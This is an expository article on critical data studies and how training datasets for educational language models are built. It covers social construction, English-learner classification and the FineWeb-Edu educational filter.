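# Critical data studies and the making of training data for educational language models

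## What critical data studies is and what educational models are trained on

Critical data studies is the field that examines how people produce data, for what purposes and in whose interest. Its researchers study the dataset itself, which most disciplines take as their starting point. They ask who decided to collect it, what categories they used, what they left out, who paid for the work and who may use the result. The field developed through the study of social media records, government databases and commercial tracking, and its education strand through the study of test scores and school software. The same questions now apply to the text and speech that developers use to build educational language models, the programs behind AI tutors, automatic essay markers and tools that comment on a teacher's lesson. An educational dataset here is a collection of text, speech or records that developers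 use to train or test a model for teaching, tutoring, marking or feedback.

### Origins of the field

As Kitchin recounts in *Critical Data Studies* (2025), a guide to the field with 413 entries, scholars long treated data as neutral building blocks. They debated how to use data, but examined it mostly to check quality or arrange access. That began to change about two decades ago, as companies and governments recorded far more of daily life and researchers in media studies, geography, sociology and several other disciplines began to study the records themselves.

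*Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011), which danah boyd and Kate Crawford presented at an Oxford symposium while both were at Microsoft Research, is an early statement that later authors still cite. They published a journal version, *Critical Questions for Big Data*, in 2012. They disputed a claim by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves and theories of human behaviour become unnecessary. They pointed out that somebody has to clean the data, which means deciding which attributes to count and which to ignore, and that enlarging a skewed sample does not correct the skew.

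Twitter was their main example. By the company's figures, 40 percent of active users signed in only to read, so a study of tweets missed them. Most researchers could get only a stream of roughly 10 percent or 1 percent of public tweets, and they did not know how the company chose them. If Twitter removed messages containing objectionable words before releasing the stream, any count of what people were discussing would be wrong, even if it covered millions of tweets. Engineers who assemble web text for language models face a similar problem, because they also filter the text before anyone counts what is in it.

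Boyd and Crawford also worried about consent and access. In 2006 a Harvard-based group began gathering the Facebook profiles of 1,700 college students and later released the data as anonymous. Other researchers soon found that they could de-anonymize parts of it, and none of the students had known that anyone was collecting their data. As for access, employees of a social media company could study records that outsiders never saw, so outsiders could not check the results. Boyd and Crawford wanted researchers to state where a dataset came from, what its weaknesses were and which questions it could not answer. They did not treat all interpretations as equally good.

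The phrase most closely associated with the field comes from Geoffrey Bowker, a historian of information systems: "Raw data is both an oxymoron and a bad idea." Gitelman and Jackson (2013), in the introduction to *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, explain that interpretation is present from the first step, because nobody can collect data before deciding what will count as an instance of it. People nonetheless speak of collecting, entering, storing and mining data, and only then interpreting it. Gitelman and Jackson compare data to photographs, which are made by light rather than an artist's hand but still depend on where the photographer chose to stand and point the camera.

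Gitelman and Jackson treat this as a modest point that hardly anyone would dispute, and they reject the inference that objectivity is a myth. Bowker's sentence is also modest, ending with the practical advice that data "should be cooked with care". The stronger thesis that a dataset is socially constructed needs its own argument. It holds that the dataset's content depends on human choices, categories and institutions that could have been different.

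The name "critical data studies" dates from *What does a critical data studies look like, and why do we care?*, in which two geographers, Dalton and Thatcher (2014), complained that existing criticism was piecemeal and mostly asked whether big data worked as advertised. Critics who ask only that have already accepted the terms of the enterprise. Dalton and Thatcher proposed seven starting points for a more systematic critique. Several repeat the arguments about rawness and size, but two are new. One rejects technological determinism, on the grounds that people design a technology for some purpose and other people may adopt it for another or refuse it. The other proposes "counter-data", modelled on the maps that indigenous groups and social movements have drawn to contest official ones. Dalton and Thatcher thought that refusing large datasets altogether, because of their ties to surveillance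 and profit, would rule out counter-data.

About ten weeks later, Kitchin and Lauriault (2014), in *Towards critical data studies*, gave the new field a unit of analysis, the "data assemblage". This is a dataset together with everything that shapes it: ways of thinking, funding, law, file formats, working habits, institutions, staff, buildings and markets. Their example is a national census. Many parties negotiate its questions, politicians fight over its cost, statutes limit what officials may publish, and businesses build secondary products from the results. The finished tables alone would not reveal most of the reasons they look as they do. For a set of tutoring conversations, the assemblage would include the platform's terms of service, the research grant, the annotators' pay and the licence under which others may download the transcripts.

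The field has since grown to thousands of papers, with its own journal, *Big Data & Society*, and regular conferences. Most of its researchers use interviews, observation and documents, though some use statistics. The field draws on feminist and other critical social theory. Kitchin acknowledges that many of its concepts are in their infancy and lack a strong empirical basis. Furman (2026), reviewing the guide, describes it as a reference work without a sustained argument. Readers can expect a rich vocabulary for questioning datasets but less measurement of how much any given choice matters. Computer scientists, some of whom have never used the phrase "critical data studies", do much of that measurement for language models.

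### The education strand

Scholars of education took up these questions almost at once as part of the study of datafication, the conversion of teaching, learning and school management into data that software can store, combine and compare. Selwyn (2014), in *Data entry*, set out a programme with four concerns: access to data and its benefits is unequal, managers use data to control staff, digital records make surveillance easier, and any representation of a pupil in data is reductive. Williamson (2016), in *Digital Education Governance*, observed that education policy researchers had paid plenty of attention to data but little to the software that carries it or to the technical companies and intermediaries that had begun to produce it.

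Jarke and Breiter (2019), in *The datafication of education*, introduced a set of cases and found that datafication had mixed consequences. On ClassDojo, an app in which teachers record pupils' behaviour, parents could receive daily updates, which might draw them into school life but also extended the monitoring of children into the home. In English early-years classes, staff used data on "ability" to group young children, and the grouping reinforced the idea that ability is fixed and that the school had measured it reliably. Some universities in the United States used predictive software to turn away applicants who seemed unlikely to finish, partly because this improved the retention figures that rankings and accreditors use to judge them.

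*Data justice in education* (2024) breaks datafication into three steps that also apply well to training data. Reduction turns a complex event into a code that a computer can store. Abstraction removes it from the setting in which it happened. Individualisation attaches the result to one pupil or teacher and invites comparison with others. Transcribing a lesson involves the first two steps, because the transcript leaves out the tone of voice, the drawing on the board and the previous week's quarrel. Whether the loss matters depends on the use. A tool that counts how often a teacher asks questions probably doesn't need to take the quarrel into account, but one that judges how well the teacher handled a silent pupil may need to.

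Some researchers have responded to the critics. Gasevic and Selwyn's *The datafication of higher education* presents a six-month email exchange between a founder of learning analytics, the field that mines student data to improve learning, and one of its most persistent opponents. Eynon and Gillani (2025), in *Computational Social Science and Critical Studies of Education and Technology*, argue that critical scholars should consider using computational methods themselves, because data scientists with little background in education now advise policymakers on it, and researchers who avoid their methods lose a chance to expose inequality at scale and to be heard. They acknowledge that such methods often bring assumptions about objectivity and behaviour that critical scholars reject.

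In *Critical studies of artificial intelligence and education*, Holmes, Mouta and a large group of colleagues (2025) tried to set out a common programme for AI in particular, drawing on a survey of 185 researchers, educators and policymakers in 56 countries. Respondents asked for research on commercial influence, the agency of teachers and pupils, democratic participation and environmental harm. Holmes and colleagues also warn that AI systems may reduce education to learning, and learning to a transaction. The respondents were probably sympathetic from the start, since the survey followed an online symposium on the same theme, so it is good evidence of what this community wants to study but weak evidence of what teachers in general think.

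Most critical data studies research on education concerns records *about* pupils, such as marks, attendance and behaviour points, which institutions use to manage those same pupils. In a language model's training data, by contrast, a pupil's essay or a teacher's remark becomes one example among thousands or millions, and the resulting model responds to other pupils, in other schools, years later. The older questions about who collects the data and who benefits still apply, but to see where they apply, one needs to know how developers build a model.

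### How developers make an educational language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, usually a word or part of a word. It generates text by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the text in a very large collection. Suppose the collection contains the sentence "Photosynthesis takes place in the chloroplasts", and the model has been given the text up to "the". The training software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chloroplasts". A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller next time, and it repeats this process across trillions of words.

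This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, kind or well explained. Whatever the collected text contains counts as correct, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Developers select part of the web using a quality filter, a rule or small model that scores documents to determine which ones enter the collection. Some filters give higher scores to pages that look educational.

A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like a tutor. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often by the same method. Training on conversations in which tutors give hints and hold back the answer makes the model more likely to give hints. Training on scored essays teaches it to predict scores. Such a score is a label, a judgement attached to a piece of data, and the person or model that assigns it is an annotator.

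Many developers then collect preference data. An annotator sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score replies, so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely an annotator is to pick each one. In the usual formula, two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being picked, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88 percent chance. The developers then adjust the language model towards replies that score highly. Some methods skip the scoring model and train on the comparisons directly. With either approach, an annotator who chooses between a hint and a full worked solution for a struggling pupil is training the model on an opinion about teaching.

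Finally, developers test the model against a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with answers or labels that they treat as correct. Researchers call these answers and labels the ground truth, although they too came from annotators or an existing exam. Benchmarks shape models indirectly, because developers keep the versions that score well and discard others. As a result, developers tend to work less on what the benchmark leaves out.

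Many educational products involve no further training. A company takes a general model from a large laboratory and writes instructions telling it to act as a patient tutor. The company may use an educational dataset only to test the result, or not at all, and it inherits all the choices the laboratory made.

Eynon and Gillani illustrate the first two stages by re-examining a study they carried out with others in 2021. The team took BERT, a language model pretrained on English books and Wikipedia, and fine-tuned it to analyse more than 800,000 parents' reviews of over 110,000 American schools. Schools in cities and schools with more affluent families were more likely to have reviews. The wording of the reviews correlated with a school's average test scores, but not with how much its pupils improved from year to year. Average test scores correlate with race and income, so parents who rely on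 the reviews may pick schools by how wealthy their pupils' families are.

Looking back, the two authors criticise their own definition of quality. The team had measured it by growth in test scores, partly because some members thought this valid, policymakers already used it, and the study needed some sensible measure. They also regret having taken school choice itself for granted. The finding about the reviews still holds, but it supports a narrower conclusion about good schools than the word "quality" suggests.

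Five kinds of educational dataset recur in this work.

| Kind of dataset | Main use | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Pretraining, for general language and subject knowledge | Authors of web pages write it; crawling organisations copy it; AI laboratories and research groups filter it |
| Pupils' essays | Training and testing models that mark or give feedback | Pupils write them, often for an exam; testing bodies, companies or researchers collect them; trained raters score them |
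| Classroom transcripts | Training and testing models that detect teaching practices and advise teachers | Teachers and pupils speak; researchers record and transcribe; annotators label the talk |
| Tutoring dialogues | Fine-tuning and testing AI tutors | Pupils and human tutors converse, usually on a company's platform; the company or its research partners select and label |
| Simulated dialogues | Producing extra training material and testing tutors without children | A language model plays the pupil, and sometimes the tutor as well; developers write its instructions |

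Boyd and Crawford borrow from the media theorist Lev Manovich a division of people into those who create data, those with the means to collect it and those with the expertise to analyse it. The last group is the smallest, and its members set the rules. The division closely fits the first four kinds of dataset in the table, though annotators form an additional group, who judge the material but seldom write the instructions they follow. It fits simulated dialogues badly because no child supplies the words. Nobody's privacy is directly at stake in the conversation, but if the simulation misrepresents children, none are there to show it.

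Turning any of these materials into a working model involves six kinds of decision. *Selection* means choosing from text that already exists. *Collection* means gathering new material, which requires choosing whose classroom to record, whose essays to keep and whose permission to ask. *Definition* means deciding what counts as an educational page, a good essay or a helpful hint, usually in a rubric or codebook, the written instructions for when each label applies. *Labelling* means applying those instructions to thousands of items and settling disagreements between annotators. *Documentation* means deciding how much to publish about the dataset, perhaps as a datasheet, a structured account of why and how the makers produced it and how others should use it. *Control* concerns who has the authority to make all these decisions, and whether a pupil, parent or teacher can refuse to take part or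 have a contribution removed later.

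## What it means to say that a dataset is socially constructed

Someone who calls a dataset socially constructed may mean that human choices shape what it contains, that those choices tend to favour people with power, or that no dataset is free of a point of view. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one and reject another. Writers often conflate them, treating the existence of a choice as proof that it served somebody powerful.

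### What the phrase implies

In *The Social Construction of What?*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1999) asked what people gain by calling something socially constructed. He noticed that people don't bother to say this of things that everyone knows people set up. A book called *The Social Construction of the Federal Reserve* would be silly. The phrase is useful only when people take a thing for granted and it seems inevitable. The constructionist answers that the thing need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many constructionists also say that it is bad as it is and that we would be better off if it were abolished or transformed. Hacking treats these as further claims, since a person can show that something was never inevitable and still be glad to have it.

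Ian Hacking sorts constructionists into six grades by how far they go. Historical constructionists trace how a thing came about and may pass no judgement on it. Ironic constructionists see that it could have been otherwise but do not know how to do without it. Reformists want to make it less bad, and unmaskers expose the interests an idea serves so that it loses its authority. Rebels think we would be better off without the thing, and revolutionaries try to get rid of it. Boyd and Crawford, who wanted researchers to state the weaknesses of their data, are reformists on this scale.

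Hacking also separates objects from ideas. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The useful claim here is that the classification "woman refugee" was constructed, by legislators, lawyers, social workers, activists and the women themselves. Calling the women's flight a construct would add little, because everyone knows that social events drive women from their homes. Hacking admits that he once confused the two himself when he wrote of child abuse that "it" was both a real evil and a construct, using one word for the behaviour, which was the evil, and the concept, which was the construct.

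Something can be socially constructed and still be a matter of fact rather than opinion. Hacking borrows the example of rent from the philosopher John Searle. Rent exists only because people invented tenancies and money, yet a tenant who owes $850 on the first of the month really does owe it. Similarly, people invented the exam and its grading scale, but there is still a fact about which grade a pupil got.

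### The label "English learner"

American school records mark some pupils as English learners, and a dataset of essays or lesson transcripts may include that label as a column. The label depends partly on the state where a child attends school, even though it looks like a plain fact about the child. According to the National Academies' *Allocating Federal Funds for State Programs for English Language Learners* (2011), federal law defines the category but leaves each state to put the definition into practice.

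Many states use the same annual test, WIDA ACCESS, which gives each pupil an overall score of up to 6. A ten-year-old who scores 4.6 overall and at least 3.5 in each part of the test would still be classified as an English learner in Illinois, where pupils need 4.8 to leave the category, according to District 146's *Exit Criteria*. The same child would leave the category in North Dakota, where the Department of Public Instruction (2025) lowered the required score from 5.0 to 4.5. The change applies only from 2025 scores onward, so a child who scored 4.6 a year earlier would have remained an English learner. In Indiana the outcome would depend on a committee. Pupils there previously needed a 5.0, but the Indiana Department of Education's *Exit Criteria for English Learners Guidance* for 2026–27 allows a committee to review further evidence for those in grade three or above who score between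 4.3 and 4.9.

Changes to a test's scoring can also affect whether pupils meet the criteria for leaving English learner status. Education Week (2017) reported that, after a change in cut-off scores, Tennessee found that almost all its English learners would have missed the state's exit criteria, and it planned to adjust those criteria temporarily. The result was presumably due to the new cut-offs rather than a sharp decline in the pupils' English within a year.

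Even within a state, a pupil's chance of losing the English learner label can depend on location. Michigan State University's news site (MSUToday, 2017) reported research on Texas, which had had statewide policies since the 1990s. A pupil in the El Paso area was nearly twice as likely to lose the label by the end of seventh grade as one performing at the same level in the Rio Grande Valley. In many states, a teacher must first recommend a pupil for review. *This Simple Procedural Change Can Improve Outcomes for English Learners* (Najarro, 2026) describes research which found that pupils become significantly more likely to leave the category when a state automates the process, as Michigan did. According to Education Week (2026), subjective criteria had kept some of them in the category.

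Hacking distinguishes objects from classifications. A child's understanding of English is an object in his sense, and would be the same whether the family lived in Chicago or Fargo. "English learner" is a classification, and the dataset column records whether it was applied to the child, based on a test, a cut-off and sometimes a teacher's opinion.

The difference can change a dataset's statistics. Suppose three pupils in a class of six are labelled English learners and get essay marks of 2, 4 and 6, while the other three get 7, 8 and 9. The averages are 4 and 8. If the state then lowers its cut-off and the pupil with the 6 leaves the category, the English learners' average falls to 3 and the other group's to 7.5. The gap widens from 4 points to 4.5, even though no pupil's writing has changed. If a developer uses records pooled from several states to check whether an essay-marking model treats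 English learners fairly, they are comparing groups whose membership rules differ by state.

The classification may also change the children. Hacking calls such a category an interactive kind, unlike "quark", because people can learn how they have been classified and act accordingly, and because institutions treat them differently. The education researcher Xu notes that pupils classified as English learners can gain key supports while losing access to important opportunities. If a pupil misses advanced courses because of the label, later records will show that the pupil took none, and a model trained on those records could treat this result of the classification as a trait of the child.

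The size of that effect is uncertain. WestEd's *Rethinking English Learner Reclassification in California* (2026) found that pupils who had reached the top level of the state's English proficiency test seemed to achieve about equally well whether they kept or lost the English learner label.

### Human choices shape the contents

Hardly anyone denies the general claim that datasets are socially constructed. By Hacking's test, the claim becomes interesting when it concerns a particular choice that people no longer notice, and someone can show that a different choice was available and would have changed the data. The cut-offs for English learners meet both conditions.

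*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on machine learning datasets, describes another case, in which a team tried to rebuild ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image recognition. The team followed the original documented procedure, including taking images from the same period, but the new version differed statistically from the original. Most of the difference came from how the team combined several annotators' answers into one label. Requiring more or less agreement between annotators produced vastly different datasets. Few users of ImageNet would have thought of the level of agreement required as part of its content.

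Paullada and colleagues conclude that ground truth labels "do not correspond to truth", but the experiment shows only that the labels depend on a threshold. One threshold may still give more accurate labels than another. Hacking calls words such as "truth", "fact" and "reality" elevator words because they raise a discussion to a level where it is hard to settle anything, and "ground truth" seems to have the same effect. It is more useful to ask which threshold the dataset's makers used and what errors it allows.

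### Whom the choices favour

The claim about power can be false in a given case, so it needs evidence about who decided and who gained. The best-known fieldwork on who decides comes from *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020). The researchers spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. Their 24 interviews also included managers at larger labelling firms and engineers at a computer vision company in Berlin.

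Miceli and colleagues found that annotators had little room to express their own prejudices, which earlier research had mostly blamed for biased labels. The client turned its needs into instructions, managers passed them down, and the annotators applied categories that other people had chosen. The researchers call this "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that come to look natural. In a field guide to working with machine learning datasets, Ciston (2025) reports similar findings from later research by Miceli and Julian Posada, in which workers faced mostly either-or labelling choices and were encouraged to ignore ambiguity.

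This is good evidence that such hierarchies exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are. Miceli and colleagues chose firms with traditional management structures, partly because they expected tensions over power to be easier to see there. They also studied image labelling, and a university team labelling classroom talk may work quite differently. Nor does who decides on the categories determine who benefits, since a client could impose ones that serve its own product or ones that serve the public well.

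Power over the task may matter more than power over any single label. Paullada and colleagues discuss a 2020 competition, GermEval, in which entrants had to build systems that reproduced a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts the students had written in German. By setting this task, the organisers assumed that a student's IQ was worth knowing and that a short text was enough to reveal it. An annotator could have worked on that dataset without making a mistake and still have had no chance to dispute either assumption.

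But it is not always obvious who has power. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) describe the dispute over whether Americans could choose more than one race on government forms. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington for the option, while many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared it would blur distinctions that policy depended on. Neither side simply represented the establishment. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), which proposes a method for taking account of power in language research, adds that the same person can be dominant in one context and part of a minority in another. For example, a teacher may have authority over the pupils in a transcript but not over the company that licenses the transcript.

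For English learners, the evidence supports only part of the claim about power. Officials set the cut-offs, and children bear the consequences. But recent changes in North Dakota, Indiana and Michigan make it easier to leave the category, which favours a child only if the child no longer needs the help. "Tend to favour people with power" is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test against each dataset.

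### No dataset without a point of view

Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, which they consider inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". In one of their examples, school administrators classify students by standardised tests, so some kinds of knowledge and skill count and others go unrecorded. Ciston extends this idea to people who use data, arguing that declining to take a position on a dataset's ethical questions is itself a position.

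The claim that every dataset has a point of view is true if having a point of view means being selective. Anyone who records one thing leaves out others, usually for a reason. Whether an omission matters depends on how the data is used. A quarrel missing from a lesson transcript, for example, may matter for one use and not another. It also doesn't follow that every selection serves a group. Because the claim is true of all datasets, it is not a criticism of any particular one. Criticising a particular dataset requires finding out what its makers left out and who would miss it.

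Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, propose a way to do this that they call a genealogy, after Michel Foucault's method of tracing how practices came to seem natural. They argue that well-known datasets work as infrastructure. Once a dataset is in everyday use, people stop thinking about how anyone built it, much as they stop thinking about plumbing. They compare the most popular datasets to the fruit flies of biology, which laboratories study because they are cheap and easy to handle and which come to stand in for more complicated things. They pose four research questions:

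1. How do the makers of datasets describe and justify their decisions?
2. What are the histories of benchmark datasets, and what circumstances shaped their creation?
3. How do benchmark datasets become authoritative, and how does that affect research?
4. What habits and norms govern the way people collect, curate and label data now?

The questions need different methods. Researchers can answer the question about justifications by reading papers and documentation. Interviews with makers help with the history, and citation patterns provide evidence about authority. A researcher has to observe work in the laboratory to learn about current habits. Denton and colleagues want the answers to make datasets contestable, meaning that people can change them as well as inspect them. Their paper proposes research and reports no findings.

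Ciston's guide is for people using an existing dataset in a project. It groups its questions under origins, usage and stewardship. For a collection of essays with an "English learner" column, a developer working through the questions about origins would ask which states and years the records came from and who applied the label. The questions about usage cover how far the new project departs from the data's original purpose. A state might have designed the label to decide who needs language lessons, while the developer wants to use it to test essay markers. The questions about stewardship cover what happens afterwards, such as whether the developer will notice if the makers revise or withdraw the data. Ciston recommends looking first for a datasheet, though many datasets have none or an incomplete one.

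Ciston also distinguishes data subjects, the people in a dataset, from "data subjectees", a coinage for anyone the resulting system affects. In education the two groups are often years apart, and the pupils who wrote the essays may have left school before the pupils whose work the model marks have learned to write. When a dataset's categories are too reductive or harmful for the purpose, Ciston advises "just don't build it", but acknowledges that the guide offers no universal answers.

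### If every dataset is constructed, why prefer one?

If a critic convinces a company that its essay dataset is constructed, the company still doesn't know which dataset to use instead, because every alternative is constructed too. *The Problem With 'Social Construction'*, a 2008 blog post, points out that if everything is a construction, then describing how people constructed something is just writing history. If some constructions are better than others, the critic needs an ethical or political theory to say which, and calling a dataset "constructed" does not provide one.

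Feminist scholars of science had faced this problem twenty years earlier. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) describes wanting a strong tool for taking apart the claims of hostile science, and finding that it took apart everyone's claims, including those feminists needed to make. She concludes that feminists had to offer a better account of the world as well as show how people had constructed knowledge. She criticizes both the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere and relativism, which she describes as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She calls both "god tricks" because they let speakers avoid answering for where they stand. She argues that objectivity comes from partial views whose holders say where they are looking from, so that others can question those views and connect them with views from elsewhere.

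This does give a reason to prefer some datasets. If the makers have stated whose essays they collected, under which rules and for what purpose, other people can find mistakes that they mostly couldn't find in a dataset of unknown origin. Haraway also gives a reason to consult people whom a classification disadvantages, since they are less likely to mistake it for a natural fact. Westside Connect's *Not All California Districts Define English Proficiency the Same* describes a girl who remained an English learner well into high school, years after the state's test had rated her English "well developed". She was well placed to notice a fault in the criteria that wouldn't be visible in a dataset recording only whether each student was an English learner.

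But Haraway warns against romanticising such positions. She writes that the standpoints of the subjugated are not "innocent" and that seeing well from them takes skill. Her argument therefore helps identify whom to ask, but it does not guarantee that they are right, and it offers little help when two teachers with the same background disagree about a pupil. She also agrees with the blogger that ethics and politics underlie disputes over what counts as rational knowledge.

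Researchers in education and psychology measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as proficiency in English, and they have long accepted that people design the measures. They ask whether a measure captures the quality well enough for a stated use, a question known in measurement theory as construct validity. Denton and colleagues point out that the categories in a labelled dataset often determine what a model trained on it will predict and how to measure its success, so the people training the model do not make these choices themselves.

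California's requirements for English learners show that evidence can favour one cut-off over another even when people constructed both. Under the system that the state has been revising, a pupil had to reach level 4 on the English proficiency test to be reclassified as proficient and, among other requirements, demonstrate basic skills comparable to those of English-proficient peers. Districts chose how to judge basic skills. The Public Policy Institute of California's *California’s English Learners Face District Roadblocks to English Fluency* found that about half of the districts that used the state's standardised test for this required a score of "standard met" or higher. In 2025 only 56 percent of English-proficient fifth-graders reached that standard, so a requirement meant to compare English learners with their peers held them to a level that nearly half of those peers did not reach.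 WestEd judged level 4 on the proficiency test to be a rigorous and validated threshold, and recommended that the state keep it and consider dropping the basic-skills requirement.

So the objection is wrong if it means that nothing can count for or against a constructed dataset. But it is partly right, because researchers can use evidence to test a measure only against a purpose that someone has chosen. WestEd compared pupils partly by their scores on another state test, while a parent might care more about whether a child can take chemistry. Any cut-off will also leave the label on some pupils who no longer need help and remove it from some who still do. Researchers can use data to estimate how many pupils fall into each group, but someone has to decide which mistake is worse.

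A validation also covers only the use the researchers tested. Level 4 may be a good cut-off for ending language support but a poor one for grouping essays when testing a marking model. To find out, a developer would have to run the test with several cut-offs and see whether the conclusion changed. This is possible only if the dataset's makers kept the pupils' scores as well as the label.

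## How web pages are selected as educational

Cut-off scores also determine which web pages enter some of the largest pretraining collections. The best-documented example is FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) released in 2024 by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They had a large language model rate web pages for "educational value" and then trained a much smaller model to copy its ratings. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used this technique but kept their data private. Hugging Face published the pages, the ratings, the prompt and the filter, so outsiders could test them.

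### From the raw web to 1.3 trillion tokens

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored snapshots of the web since 2007. They extracted the text from 96 snapshots, kept the pages that a language detector identified as English, and removed adult sites and many duplicates. They also applied simple rules about form. One rule removed any page on which 12 percent or fewer of the lines ended in a punctuation mark, which cut about a tenth of the text in a trial. They made most of these choices by training more than 70 small models on different versions of the data and comparing their scores on the same set of benchmarks.

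To find the educational part, they gave 460,000 FineWeb pages to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The prompt served as the rubric. It set the level as "from primary school to grade school" and let a page earn up to five points, one for each of these criteria:

1. The page has some basic information relevant to educational topics, even if it also carries advertisements.
2. It touches on matters pertinent to education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or mixed with other material.
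3. It suits educational use, is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula, much as the opening of a textbook might.
4. It is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below, in a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions.
5. It is outstanding, easy to follow and perfectly suited to primary or grade school, with nothing complex or non-educational in it.

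The stated range of levels is odd, because "grade school" is usually an American name for primary school. Elsewhere Penedo and colleagues describe the target as grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They chose this level partly to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. As a result, an excellent explanation of calculus can earn three points but should not earn five. The criteria do not cover whether a page is accurate.

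Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), who built a multilingual filter described in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, wanted 100 pages at each score from this set of ratings but found only 11 with the top score of five among roughly 450,000.

Running a model as large as Llama on all of FineWeb would have cost far too much, so the team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of Llama's ratings. An existing program turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The classifier then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict Llama's score. The team rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a prediction of 2.5 was enough. This discarded about 91 percent of FineWeb's tokens.

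On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82 percent at this threshold. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher with the share of pages rated 3 or higher that the classifier accepted. Because Llama's ratings were the ground truth, the score measures how well a small model copies a large one, but not whether Llama's ratings were right.

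### Do exam questions reward exam-style text?

Penedo and colleagues trained one model on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and an identical one on as much FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy was 33 percent with FineWeb and 37 percent with FineWeb-Edu. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so the lead over guessing grew from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 46 percent with FineWeb to 57 percent with FineWeb-Edu. They also report a marked gain on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science facts, but show it only on a graph.

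An obvious objection is that this is circular. The rubric gives points to pages that resemble a school textbook with exercises, and the benchmarks consist of exam questions, so a model trained on the chosen pages will naturally do well. The larger gain came on ARC, the test closest to the rubric's school level, which fits this objection. The team also used the same kind of test to set the filter's threshold and then to judge the filter. It chose a threshold of 3 as the best compromise between scores on tests of knowledge and on tests such as HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations.

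*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on this question. It examines a related type of filter, a classifier trained to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from ordinary web text. Developers keep the pages that look most like the reference set. Models did best on ARC's easier questions when those questions were the reference set. Other reference sets also raised ARC scores, but the models often became worse at predicting the reference documents themselves, which would be unexpected if the filter worked by finding similar text.

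The explanation lies in how such a classifier ranks pages. If it works perfectly, and has seen equal numbers of both kinds of document, its score for a page is

p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web)),

where each p is the probability of meeting such a page in that collection. Suppose one kind of page has a probability of 10 in a million in the reference set and 5 in a million on the web, and another has 4 and 1. Their scores are 0.67 and 0.80. The second kind ranks higher although it is less typical of the reference set, because it is so rare on the ordinary web. The filter thus works largely by getting rid of what is common in raw web text, much of which is noise.

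Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores track quality more generally. In one experiment, they scrambled the words in some documents. Models trained on less scrambled text were mostly better at predicting even the more scrambled text, as expected if cleaner data is better to learn from. Text ranked by the filter did not show this pattern. The researchers conclude that developers should treat such filtering only as a way to match evaluations more closely. Their experiments used mostly small models and did not include FineWeb-Edu's own classifier, which learned to predict ratings rather than sort text into two classes, so their conclusion applies to it only by analogy.

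The circularity seems real, but it matters less for education than it would elsewhere. A science tutor should know school science, so an 11-point gain on ARC is worth having. The gain doesn't show that the selected pages teach well, or that a model trained on them explains anything well to a ten-year-old. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks, using models they had not fine-tuned.

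### Which subjects and kinds of writing lose out

Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from each dataset. FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of pages on education, history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, finance and law, on entertainment, and on travel and property. A bookkeeping teacher might disagree that business pages are less educational, but the rubric's third point depends on school curricula.

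They also measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted other kinds of text, using perplexity, which is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty per token. Lower perplexity is better. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the change in the penalty itself.

| Text | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
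| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 | −0.32 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −0.25 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +0.33 |
| Tweets in language associated with white Americans | 98.5 | 192.4 | +0.67 |
| Tweets in language associated with African Americans | 246.9 | 575.1 | +0.85 |

The filter therefore makes a model somewhat worse at understanding informal writing and encyclopedia articles about films and television. It improves the model's results on research papers, even though the team had set the school level low to avoid favouring such papers.

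### Substance or style

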